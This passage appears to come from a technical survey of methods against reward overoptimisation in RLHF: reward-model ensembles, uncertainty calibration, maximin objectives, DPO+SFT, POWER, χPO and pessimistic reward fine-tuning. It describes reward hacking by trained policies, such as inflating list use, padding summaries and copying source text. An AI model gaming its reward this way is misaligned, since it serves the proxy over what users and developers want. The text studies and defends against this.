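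Pessimism added little in these tests. The mean rule was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was inferior overall, although the more conservative rules came out slightly ahead with small reward models on the Reddit task. (For the penalty on disagreement, Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation and not the variance.)

Even the pretraining ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot for helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the human comparisons to roughly 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. In each case every reward model in the ensemble scored the change as an improvement, so no rule based on differences between their scores could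 have penalised it.

Reward models can share an error even without a strong bias in the labels. They favoured lists even though lists were about as common among the rejected answers as among the preferred ones. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can take the policy into regions where every ensemble member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

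Coste and colleagues could not have detected the effects of a consistent human bias, because their labels, like those in Gao and colleagues' gold-reward experiment, could not contain one. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, so their more cautious conclusion is probably closer to what a developer would experience.

Memory requirements push developers towards less diverse ensembles. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, a 2025 paper on variation between reward models, the full reward model built on Gemma-2B-IT takes up 9.34 gigabytes, so ten copies would need about 93. The paper instead attaches ten separate output layers of 2,048 weights each to one shared network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) also shares one network between several output layers, and it combines their scores with the minimum rule.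 Ensemble members that share nearly all their parameters could have even more mistakes in common than those in Eisenstein and colleagues' fine-tuning ensembles.

### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single principle. They treat a response's reward as a random quantity with a distribution $p(r)$. For an ensemble, this distribution gives each member's score the same probability. They then imagine an opponent who may replace $p$ with any other distribution $Q$ to make the average reward as low as possible, but who pays a price $\beta$ for each nat of divergence from $p$. The effective reward is the result of the opponent's best choice:

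$$\tilde r = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $Q$ to zero gives

$$Q^*(r) = \frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

The opponent shifts probability towards low rewards, and more strongly when $\beta$ is small. Taking the logarithm of $Q^*/p$ gives $-r/\beta - \log Z$, so the price of this choice is $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r] - \beta\log Z$. Adding the average reward $\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}[r]$ cancels the first term and leaves

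$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $\beta$ is very large, the penalty prevents the opponent from changing the probabilities much, and the effective reward is close to the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty disappears, the opponent puts all the probability on the lowest score, and the effective reward becomes the minimum. If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula simplifies exactly to $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

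Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten reward models, of which eight rate a suspect response highly and two do not. Suppose the eight give it a score of 2 and the two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the minimum is −2. At $\beta=1$ the effective reward is

$$-\log\big(0.8\,e^{-2} + 0.2\,e^{2}\big) = -\log(1.586) \approx -0.46.$$

The two dissenting members make up 20% of the ensemble but have 93% of the probability in the opponent's distribution. The table compares the effective reward with the variance rule at $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. The variance of the ten scores is 2.56.

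| $\beta$ | Effective reward | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

The variance rule and the exact formula agree when $\beta$ is large. At $\beta = 0.25$ the variance rule gives the response −3.92, although no member scored it below −2. Hahami and colleagues divide by nine instead of ten when they calculate the variance, which lowers the result further, to −4.49. The rule goes wrong because it treats the scores as normally distributed. A normal distribution has no lower limit, so an opponent that faces only a small penalty for its changes can reach rewards that no member gave. The exact formula never gives a result below the lowest score.

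Small values of $\beta$ are common in practice. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\beta$ as in the policy's KL penalty, which would remove the need to tune $\lambda$. In a PPO run with a KL penalty of 0.01, Coste and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, whereas this suggestion would set it to 50. The exact formula is hardly milder. For $k$ members it exceeds the minimum by at most $\beta\log k$, or 0.016 for five members, so it would be nearly the same as taking the minimum, which Eisenstein and colleagues found inferior. Hahami and colleagues note that the two coefficients need not be equal and that a tuned $\lambda$ may compensate for poor uncertainty estimates. Their paper contains no experiments, so it is still unclear whether the suggested value works.

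Small ensembles also give poor estimates of the variance. For five members with normally distributed scores, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few scores give even less information about the rest of the distribution. The example shows why that advice is risky when $\beta$ is small and the members split into two groups.

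Lowering the reward where it is uncertain is also a choice. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment of the policy objective, with no opponent, gives the same formula with both minus signs reversed. Uncertainty then raises the reward, so the suspect response would score 1.78 at $\beta=1$, above its mean.

### Calibration of reward uncertainty

Each of these rules depends on an uncertainty estimate that matches how often the reward model is wrong. A model's predictions are calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives a response an 80% chance of winning, that response wins about 80% of the time. Uncertainty bounds need a similar check that the actual share of wins lies between the lower and upper predictions. Hahami and colleagues argue that ordinary preference labels harm calibration, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference can both become a label of 1.

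Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, compared four ways of estimating the uncertainty. Two were ensembles, one with several small output networks on a shared model and the other with several sets of lightweight adjustments to all its layers. Another method switched off random parts of a DPO-trained model and measured how much its implicit reward varied. The last was a Bayesian output layer, which computes the uncertainty of a response with features $z$ as

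$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z},$$

where $H$ adds up the feature differences in the training comparisons in the same way as $\Sigma$ does. This is essentially the width from pessimistic maximum likelihood. It is affordable here because the rest of the network stays fixed.

Yang and colleagues trained these models on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and evaluated them on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Their main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of output networks on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the network fixed improved considerably when it had already been trained as a reward model on 26 million comparisons. In the two models whose calibration the paper examines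 in detail, the average calibration error was below 0.1 for the predictions and below 0.01 for the bounds. Gains diminished as models got larger, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. They deliberately did not train any policies, so their results don't show which method best prevents reward hacking.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) predict a range for each reward. Their reward model learns several quantiles of the rating a response might receive. They use a held-out fifth of the training data to set the width of the ranges so that about 90% of them contain the actual rating. The policy would train with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average.

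In Pan and colleagues' example, a concise and helpful answer scores 8 and a padded one scores 20, in a group of four that averages 9. Ordinary GRPO discourages the helpful answer and strongly encourages the padded one. Pan and colleagues multiply each response's deviation from the average by a weight that approaches zero as the response's reward range widens, so the padded answer has little influence on training. This is milder than pessimism, which could push an uncertain response's score below the average and so discourage it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also scales rewards down, based on uncertainty in both the reward model and people's preferences.

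Pan and colleagues measured how well their model predicts ratings for the half of the test responses it is most confident about. On the HelpSteer dataset it explained 54% of the variation in ratings, compared with 40% for an ordinary ensemble and 36% for a model evaluated on a random half. On UltraFeedback the figures were 79%, 63% and 56%. These figures depend on the accuracy of the predictions as well as the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments cover only reward prediction, and they leave broader tests of policy training to future work.

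The coverage guarantee also applies only to responses from the same distribution as the held-out data. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable as the policy moves away from that distribution, which is when a defence against reward hacking matters most.

A penalty based on distance does not need the reward models to disagree. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives one from the features $h$ of a response and the covariance $\Sigma_{\text{sft}}$ of those features among the initial model's responses. The penalty is proportional to

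$$\sqrt{h^\top \Sigma_{\text{sft}}^{-1} h},$$

which grows when a response differs from the initial model's usual output in unusual ways. It could therefore discourage an extreme response that every member of an ensemble overrates. But like the KL penalty, it measures distance from the initial model and not coverage.

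## Optimising against the worst reward that fits the data

The maximin approach scores each policy under the least favourable reward function that still explains the comparisons, then picks the policy with the highest score. It uses neither confidence widths, which are hard to compute for a neural network, nor an ensemble, which samples only a few of the reward models that fit the data.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, write the problem as a game between the policy and an adversary:

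$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big\{L(r)+\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y')]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\Big\}.$$

The adversary picks $r$ from $\mathcal R$, the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent. It tries to lower the policy's reward relative to that of a baseline policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, but is penalised by $L(r)$, the average cross-entropy loss on the comparisons, which rises if $r$ contradicts the labels. A larger $\eta$ gives the reward difference more weight relative to the loss, which lets the adversary depart further from the data.

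In the three-option problem, annotators compared options 1 and 2 a thousand times, and option 3 won its only comparison by luck. Take $\eta = 0.01$ and let the baseline always choose option 2. Against a policy that always chooses option 3, lowering that option's reward by one unit gains the adversary 0.01 and adds at most 1/1001 to the loss, because only one comparison involves option 3, so the adversary lowers the reward as far as the class allows. Against a policy that always chooses option 1, the adversary has to contradict a thousand comparisons and can reduce option 1's lead over option 2 only from 1 to 0.95. The discount therefore depends on the amount of evidence, even though the method doesn't require counting comparisons or inverting a matrix.

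### Why the objective subtracts a baseline

Without a baseline, the adversary could subtract 100 from the reward of every response. The loss would stay the same because it depends only on reward differences, but every policy's score would fall by $100\eta$. If the class had no lower limit on rewards, the adversary could lower the score indefinitely and the problem would have no solution. With the baseline, such a shift lowers the policy's and the baseline's average rewards equally, so the objective doesn't change. The objective then measures how far the policy's average reward exceeds the baseline's, which can be estimated from comparisons.

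The choice of baseline also determines which policy is safe from the adversary. A policy identical to the baseline has a lead of zero under every reward function, so no choice of $r$ can make its lead negative. Liu and colleagues require the data to cover the baseline, and use the dataset's distribution of preferred responses as theirs.

### From a game to a supervised loss

Solving the game directly would require fitting a new adversarial reward model for every policy tried during training. Liu and colleagues remove the adversary in four steps, written here for a single prompt.

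They first reverse the order of play, so that the reward function is chosen first and the policy responds. The order usually matters because the second player can react to the first. A minimax theorem gives the two games the same value if the objective is concave in the policy, the class $\mathcal R$ is compact and the objective is "convex-like" in the reward. Convex-like means that for any two reward functions and any weighting of them, the class contains a third whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of theirs under every policy. Reward functions that are weighted sums of fixed features satisfy this condition, because averaging two of them gives another. The KL penalty ensures that each reward function has a single best policy, so the solution of the reversed game also solves the original one.

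The second step uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, from which DPO also starts. For a fixed $r$, this policy, $\pi_r$, achieves a value of $\beta\log Z(x)$, which leaves a problem in $r$ alone:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big\{L(r)+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z(x)-r(x,y')\big]\Big\}.$$

Third, they write the reward in terms of its best policy, as in the derivation of DPO. The expression in square brackets becomes $-\beta\log\pi_r(y'|x)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $r$, so it drops out.

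Finally, they make the same substitution in $L(r)$, where $Z$ cancels as before and the DPO loss appears. Searching over reward functions has become searching over policies:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\Big\{L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y'|x)\big]\Big\}.$$

If the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses, the added term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating them. The result is DPO+SFT, which Liu and colleagues call Regularized Preference Optimization. The adversary favours reward functions that rate the baseline's responses highly, because these reduce the policy's lead over the baseline. In DPO, giving a response a higher reward means giving it a higher probability, so the supervised loss has the same effect by making the preferred responses more probable.

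### What the supervised term changes

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The initial model gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the only comparison favours a over b. The DPO loss is then

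$$\log\big(1+(\pi(b)/\pi(a))^{\beta}\big),$$

which reaches its minimum whenever $\pi(b)=0$ and $\pi(a)$ is positive. A policy that splits its probability equally between a and the worthless c has the same loss as one that always chooses a. Adding $-\log\pi(a)$ removes the tie in favour of a.

The supervised term adds a direction to DPO's update, towards a higher probability for the preferred response. Changing $\beta$ would not have the same effect, because for each comparison it changes only the size of DPO's update and not its direction, which always raises the probability of one response relative to the other.

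Imitation has a drawback, however, because some preferred responses are poor. In the three-option problem, option 2 wins about 27% of its comparisons with option 1. With a very large $\eta$, the policy would copy the winners and choose option 2 about 27% of the time, even though it is clear from the data that option 1 is better.

Liu and colleagues tested the combined loss on two models of about 7 billion parameters, with $\eta = 0.005$, selected on held-out data. GPT-4 preferred their answers to those of a DPO-trained model 56% of the time for the first model and 54% for the second. Each figure comes from 150 comparisons, so chance could move it by about eight points, and neither establishes an advantage. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second. In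 Rashidinejad and Tian's tests on 8-billion-parameter models, DPO+SFT beat DPO on this benchmark in only one of four settings, although they were testing a rival method.

The term kept preferred responses much more likely during training than under DPO. But the term directly rewards making those responses likely, so this result doesn't show that the answers improved.

Huang and colleagues prove that DPO+SFT can lose its theoretical guarantee when the class of policies is not convex, and they argue that convexity does not hold for large language models. For instance, averaging the outputs of two neural networks may not give the output of any single network of the same kind. Their counterexample to the guarantee has only two possible reward functions, with none in between, so reversing the order of play is no longer valid.

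### POWER and weighted entropy

Liu and colleagues' guarantee is also weak when the data clearly show that a certain kind of answer is good but the initial model almost never produces it. This is because the bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of a competing policy includes the competing policy's KL divergence from the initial model. Rashidinejad and Tian call the resulting failure underoptimisation, in which training misses well-supported improvements because they are far from the initial model.

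Their method, POWER, keeps the game and the baseline but replaces the KL penalty with weighted entropy. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different responses. The weighted version, which Silviu Guiaşu introduced in 1971, gives each response a weight $w(y)$:

$$H_w(\pi) = -\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y|x)\log\pi(y|x).$$

For a fixed reward function, POWER's policy maximises $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\beta H_w(\pi)$. The entropy term discourages it from always giving the same answer, but no longer pulls it towards the initial model. Setting the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero gives

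$$r(x,y)=\beta\,w(y)\big(\log\pi_r(y|x)+1\big)+\lambda(x),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt and cancels in comparisons. POWER's implicit reward is therefore $\beta w(y)(\log\pi(y|x)+1)$, in place of DPO's $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

For the weight, Rashidinejad and Tian choose $1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. With preferred responses as the baseline, the practical loss for one comparison is

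$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi(y^+|x)}{|y^+|}-\frac{\log\pi(y^-|x)}{|y^-|}+\frac{1}{|y^+|}-\frac{1}{|y^-|}\right]\right)-\eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(y^+|x)}{|y^+|}.$$

The first two fractions are average log probabilities per token. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 200, and the model gives every token a probability of $1/e$, or 37%. The total log probabilities are −100 and −200, which would put the preferred response far ahead merely because it is shorter, but both averages are −1.

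The difference between the next two fractions is a margin that depends only on length. Here it is $0.01-0.005=0.005$, too small to matter much. If a one-token answer is preferred to a 200-token answer, the margin is 0.995, equivalent to a 2.7-fold change in the average token's probability. The margin favours the shorter response, so when that response is labelled as preferred, training can fit the label with a smaller increase in the response's probability.

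The last term is the supervised loss on the preferred response, again averaged over tokens.

SimPO's loss is similar:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi(y^+|x)}{|y^+|}-\frac{\log\pi(y^-|x)}{|y^-|}\right]-\gamma\right),$$

with a margin $\gamma$ that the developer sets once for all pairs. POWER calculates its margin from the two lengths instead and adds the supervised term. For two responses of equal length with $\eta=0$, its loss is the same as SimPO's with $\gamma=0$.

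The derivation of POWER's loss omits a term that depends on the policy. The value of the policy's problem includes $\beta$ times the policy's expected weight, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[w(y)]$, which Rashidinejad and Tian treat as a constant, although it is constant only if every response has the same weight. With inverse-length weights, the exact loss would also contain $\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[1/|y|]$, and estimating this would require sampling from the policy during training. For responses of at least 100 tokens, the expectation is at most 0.01, so omitting the term probably changes little. But the practical loss then only approximates the game that the theorem covers.

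### What POWER guarantees

Theorem 1 compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with any competing policy $\pi$ whose responses the data cover. It rests on these assumptions:

- The $N$ comparisons are independent draws from a distribution $\mu$, which need not come from the initial model, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The true reward $r^*$ belongs to the class $\mathcal R$.
- Every reward function in the class gives values between 0 and $R$.
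- The class has a finite covering number $\mathcal N$, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to within about $1/((1+e^R)N)$ everywhere.
- The concentrability coefficient $C$ of the competing policy is finite.
- The learned policy solves the game exactly, with $\beta=1/\sqrt N$ and $\eta$ proportional to $\iota/((1+e^R)^2\sqrt N)$, where $\iota=\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}$.

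Write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's average true reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and for some constant $c$,

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J(\pi)-\frac{c}{\sqrt N}\Big((C^2+1)(1+e^R)^2\,\iota+H_w(\pi)\Big).$$

Replacing the game with a single loss also requires the condition that allows reversing the order of play, so Huang and colleagues' objection about convexity applies to the proof for POWER's loss too.

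The weights matter because they affect how large the entropy term can be. If each response is weighted by its inverse length, the term is at most the logarithm of the product of the maximum length and the vocabulary size. For responses of up to 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this is about 18 nats. If every response had a weight of 1, the entropy could be as high as about 11,500 nats. The KL divergence in Liu and colleagues' bound has no such limit.

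The concentrability coefficient measures how badly a reward function can misjudge the competing policy while still looking accurate on the data. Let $\Delta_r$ be the error of a reward function $r$ on a pair of responses:

$$\Delta_r(y,y')=\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)-\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big).$$

Then

$$C=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[\Delta_r(y,y')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\mu}[\Delta_r(y,y')^2]}}\right\}.$$

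The numerator is how much $r$ underestimates the policy's lead over the baseline, and the denominator is $r$'s typical error on pairs like those in the dataset. The $\sup$ is the largest value of this ratio over all $r$ in the class.

In the Type I example, a policy that always chooses option 1 has a coefficient of about 0.27, because the data leave almost no uncertainty about its lead over the baseline. In the Type II example, a policy that always chooses the good but rare option 3 has a coefficient of about $\sqrt N$, or 32 for 1,001 comparisons. The bound's $C^2/\sqrt N$ term is then about $\sqrt N$, which grows with the dataset, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for that policy.

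A simpler form of concentrability leaves out the reward class and uses the probability ratio by which Song and colleagues define coverage. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof that if this ratio is infinite for the best policy, no algorithm can be guaranteed to improve on the policy that produced the data. POWER's coefficient is never larger than a corresponding ratio for pairs of responses and can be much smaller. If the reward model generalises well, comparisons of similar responses can determine the reward of a response that never appears in the data.

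### Where the constant comes from

The proof weighs what the adversary gains by misjudging the competing policy against what it pays. A reward function with a typical error of $\Delta$ on the data can underestimate that policy's lead by at most $C\Delta$. The labels reveal the error only through the preference probabilities. If $\kappa$ is a lower bound on the slope of the logistic function between $-R$ and $R$, the error raises the average loss by at least $2\kappa^2\Delta^2$, apart from chance variation. The adversary's net gain is at most

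$$C\Delta-\frac{2\kappa^2\Delta^2}{\eta}\;\le\;\frac{C^2\eta}{8\kappa^2}.$$

Chance variation in the labels adds a term proportional to $\iota^2/(\eta N)$. The earlier term grows with $\eta$ and this one shrinks, so the best exchange rate $\eta$ is proportional to $\kappa\iota/\sqrt N$, which makes the total proportional to $(C^2+1)\,\iota/(\kappa\sqrt N)$. The proof uses $\kappa=1/(1+e^R)^2$, so the bound contains a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$.

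This factor is about 14 for $R=1$ and about 22,000 for $R=5$. Setting $R=1$ is unrealistic because it means that no response can beat another more than 73% of the time. If annotators prefer a fluent answer to gibberish 99% of the time, $R$ has to be close to 5.

Liu and colleagues give explicit constants for their version of the theorem, so we can estimate how much data such a bound requires. The estimates here assume that $C=1$ and $\iota=1$, both very favourable values, and ignore the KL term. Guaranteeing a loss of at most a tenth of the reward range then takes about 29,000 comparisons for $R=1$ and about 3 billion for $R=5$. With 61,000 comparisons, roughly the size of the UltraFeedback dataset that Rashidinejad and Tian used, the bound for $R=5$ is about 111, although no policy can lose more than 5.

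Realistic reward models would need even more comparisons, because the number needed is proportional to $\iota^2$, which grows roughly with the number of adjustable parameters. For a reward model that adjusts only 4,096 output weights, $\iota^2$ would already be in the thousands.

The constant is larger than it needs to be because the proof uses too small a value for the minimum slope of the logistic function between $-R$ and $R$. The exact minimum is $e^R/(1+e^R)^2$, which is $e^R$ times larger. With this value, the same argument gives the smaller factor found in the guarantee for pessimistic maximum likelihood, and the 3 billion comparisons fall to about 136,000. A reward model with thousands of adjustable weights would still need hundreds of millions. The theorem identifies which policies POWER can compete with and how the error shrinks with more data, but it gives no useful numerical guarantee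 for the datasets that developers have.

The remaining exponential factor comes from comparisons between responses of very different quality, where the logistic function is nearly flat. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) applies this to online RLHF, where developers collect new comparisons during training and can choose which responses to pair. Pairing a new response with one from a much weaker policy gives little information, because the new response wins even if it is mediocre.

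*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) avoids the logistic function in the policy update. The method samples two responses, obtains a reward for each, and fits the policy's log-probability ratios to the reward difference by least squares. Its adversary shifts the data distribution rather than the reward function, which guards against differences between users' and annotators' preferences. For linear rewards and sufficiently varied data, the error bounds have no exponential factor. But the method takes the reward function as given. If developers fit that function to Bradley–Terry comparisons, the flat part of the logistic curve causes the same difficulty when they fit it.

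### POWER on the two constructed examples

Proposition 4 applies POWER's practical loss to the Type I and Type II examples. Every response in these examples has length one, so the margin is zero. As before, the best values of $\theta(1)$ and $\theta(2)$ are known.

In the Type I example, the unlucky label pushes $\theta(3)$ up. Together with option 3's single appearance among the preferred responses, it contributes at most $(1+\eta)/N$ to the slope of the objective. The other preferred responses are all options 1 and 2, and making them more likely leaves less probability for option 3. This pushes $\theta(3)$ down with a slope of at least $\eta/(2+e)$. The downward push wins if

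$$\eta>\frac{2+e}{N-(2+e)},$$

which is about 0.005 for 1,001 comparisons. POWER then finds the best allowed policy for any $\beta$, with an average true reward of 0.58.

With a uniform initial policy and responses of length one, POWER's loss is identical to that of DPO+SFT, so DPO+SFT solves the example too, and weighted entropy does not explain POWER's success. SimPO fails because it has no supervised term.

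In the Type II example, POWER fails for every $\beta$ and $\eta$. Option 3 is now the good option, and it lost its only comparison. The preference term pushes $\theta(3)$ down, and so does the supervised term, because option 3 never appears among the preferred responses. The loss does not depend on the initial policy, which already favoured option 3. The average true reward falls from 0.58 to 0.33, the same drop as under DPO.

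A different baseline would change both results. Liu and colleagues mention the initial model's responses as another choice. The table shows the average true reward for 1,001 comparisons, with $\beta=1$ and with $\eta=0.01$ where there is a supervised term.

| Supervised term | Type I example | Type II example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Imitates preferred responses | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Imitates the initial policy | 0.45 | 0.51 |
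| *Best allowed policy* | *0.58* | *0.58* |

With the initial policy as the baseline, POWER keeps most of what that policy did well in the Type II example, but in the Type I example it also keeps much of that policy's preference for a poor option. Consistent with the Type II result, the theorem implies that the learned policy cannot be much worse than the initial one once the dataset is large enough. This follows because the initial policy's lead over itself is always zero, which makes its concentrability coefficient zero too. Rashidinejad and Tian keep preferred responses as the baseline and use the dynamic labels in POWER-DL to address Type II reward hacking.

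### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues reach a similar guarantee without an adversary. They keep the penalty for moving away from the initial model but make it much stricter, by adding the chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

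KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas the chi-squared penalty depends on the ratio itself. Suppose a policy gives 10% of its probability to a response that the initial model produces once in 10,000 attempts, a ratio of 1,000. The response adds about 0.7 to the KL divergence but about 50 to the chi-squared divergence.

The stricter penalty is a form of pessimism if the data come from the initial model, because the probability ratio then measures coverage. Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient of a policy as

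$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

They prove that a reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most about the square root of the product of $C_\pi$ and the model's average squared error on the data. Penalising the chi-squared divergence therefore directly penalises the policies for which the reward may be least accurate.

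In the training loss, the change from DPO takes one line. χPO replaces the logarithm of the ratio $z=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with $\phi(z)=z+\log z$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\text{clip}\left[\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}\right)-\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)\right]\right).$$

Clipping limits the implicit reward gap to between $-2R$ and $2R$. The logarithm is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty can set a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the formula that converts rewards into policies. Any positive weight on the logarithm prevents this.

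Under a KL penalty, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about $\exp(R/\beta)$. With χPO, the limit is about $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the two limits are about 22,000 and 11.

This limit matters in Huang and colleagues' example with two possible reward functions. Training may select the wrong function because no comparison includes either of two rare responses. A common response with a reward of 0.5 is a safe alternative. With $n$ comparisons, χPO gives the wrongly favoured response a probability of at most about $1/(\beta n)$, so setting $\beta$ near $1/\sqrt n$ keeps the loss relative to the safe response near $1/\sqrt n$. DPO needs a $\beta$ above roughly $1/(2\log n)$ to avoid the wrongly favoured response, and a penalty that large keeps the policy from shifting enough towards the safe one. With 100 million comparisons, χPO can use a $\beta$ of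 about 0.0001, while DPO needs about 0.027.

For a suitable $\beta$, the general guarantee is that the learned policy's average true reward falls short of a competing policy's by at most a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from and $V$ limits their implicit reward gaps. The labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and one of the available policies must maximise the true reward minus χPO's penalty. The suitable $\beta$ depends on the unknown $C_\pi$. A setting that doesn't require knowing it replaces $\sqrt{C_\pi}$ with $C_\pi$. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 for $R=5$, so this bound is no more informative for ordinary datasets than POWER's.

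χPO has the advantage that its proof doesn't reverse the order of a game, so it needs no convexity. Its coverage coefficient, however, takes no account of how well the reward model generalises. A response that the initial model almost never gives counts as poorly covered even if the reward model can judge it from similar ones.

The guarantee assumes that the data come from the initial model. If they don't, the penalty discourages responses that the data support well but the initial model rarely gives, and does little to discourage poorly supported responses that the initial model often gives.

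Rashidinejad and Tian's tests fit this explanation. In two settings they trained on existing datasets of other models' responses, and χPO scored 7 and 9 percentage points below DPO on the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate. In two others they sampled the responses from the initial model, and χPO scored 1 point above DPO in one and the same in the other. The source of the data may not be the only cause, because the initial model also differed between the settings. Where it supplied the responses, it had already been through extensive instruction tuning.

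## Training the reward model itself to be pessimistic

Deriving the DPO+SFT loss from a game between a policy and an adversary requires a KL penalty, because the derivation uses the formula that converts rewards into policies. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) removes the penalty and keeps a separate reward model. Its method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), trains the reward model to give lower scores to the responses a policy would pick by maximising the reward. Developers can then optimise a policy against the finished reward model, in principle without further safeguards.

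### How PET works

PET starts from a reward model that already fits the comparisons. Each training step takes a batch of prompts and does the following:

1. The initial model generates $n$ responses to each prompt, and PET keeps the one with the highest score. In the main tests $n$ was 64.
2. The initial model generates one more response, the reference response, with less randomness in the sampling.
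3. An update lowers the score of the chosen response relative to the reference response, while also reducing the loss on a batch of human comparisons.

Written as one objective, this is

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big\{L(r)+\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{r,n}}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y')]\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\pi_{r,n}$ is best-of-$n$ sampling with the reward $r$, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ produces the reference responses. Xu and colleagues' settings correspond to $\eta=0.1$. As in the maximin game, the loss $L(r)$ protects scores that many comparisons support.

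### From a game to plain minimisation

Solving the full game would normally require training a new policy for every update of the reward model. Xu and colleagues avoid this by allowing only best-of-$n$ policies, which draw $n$ responses from the initial model and keep one according to some reward function.

The best such policy under $r$ selects by $r$ itself, because selecting by a different reward function cannot give a higher score under $r$ from the same $n$ responses. Sampling and sorting therefore solve the maximisation over policies, which leaves only the minimisation over reward functions.

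The gradient is also simple. The chosen response depends on the reward model, but a small enough change to the model doesn't change which response scores highest. PET can therefore treat the choice as fixed during each update, except where two responses tie.

### The guarantee and its limits

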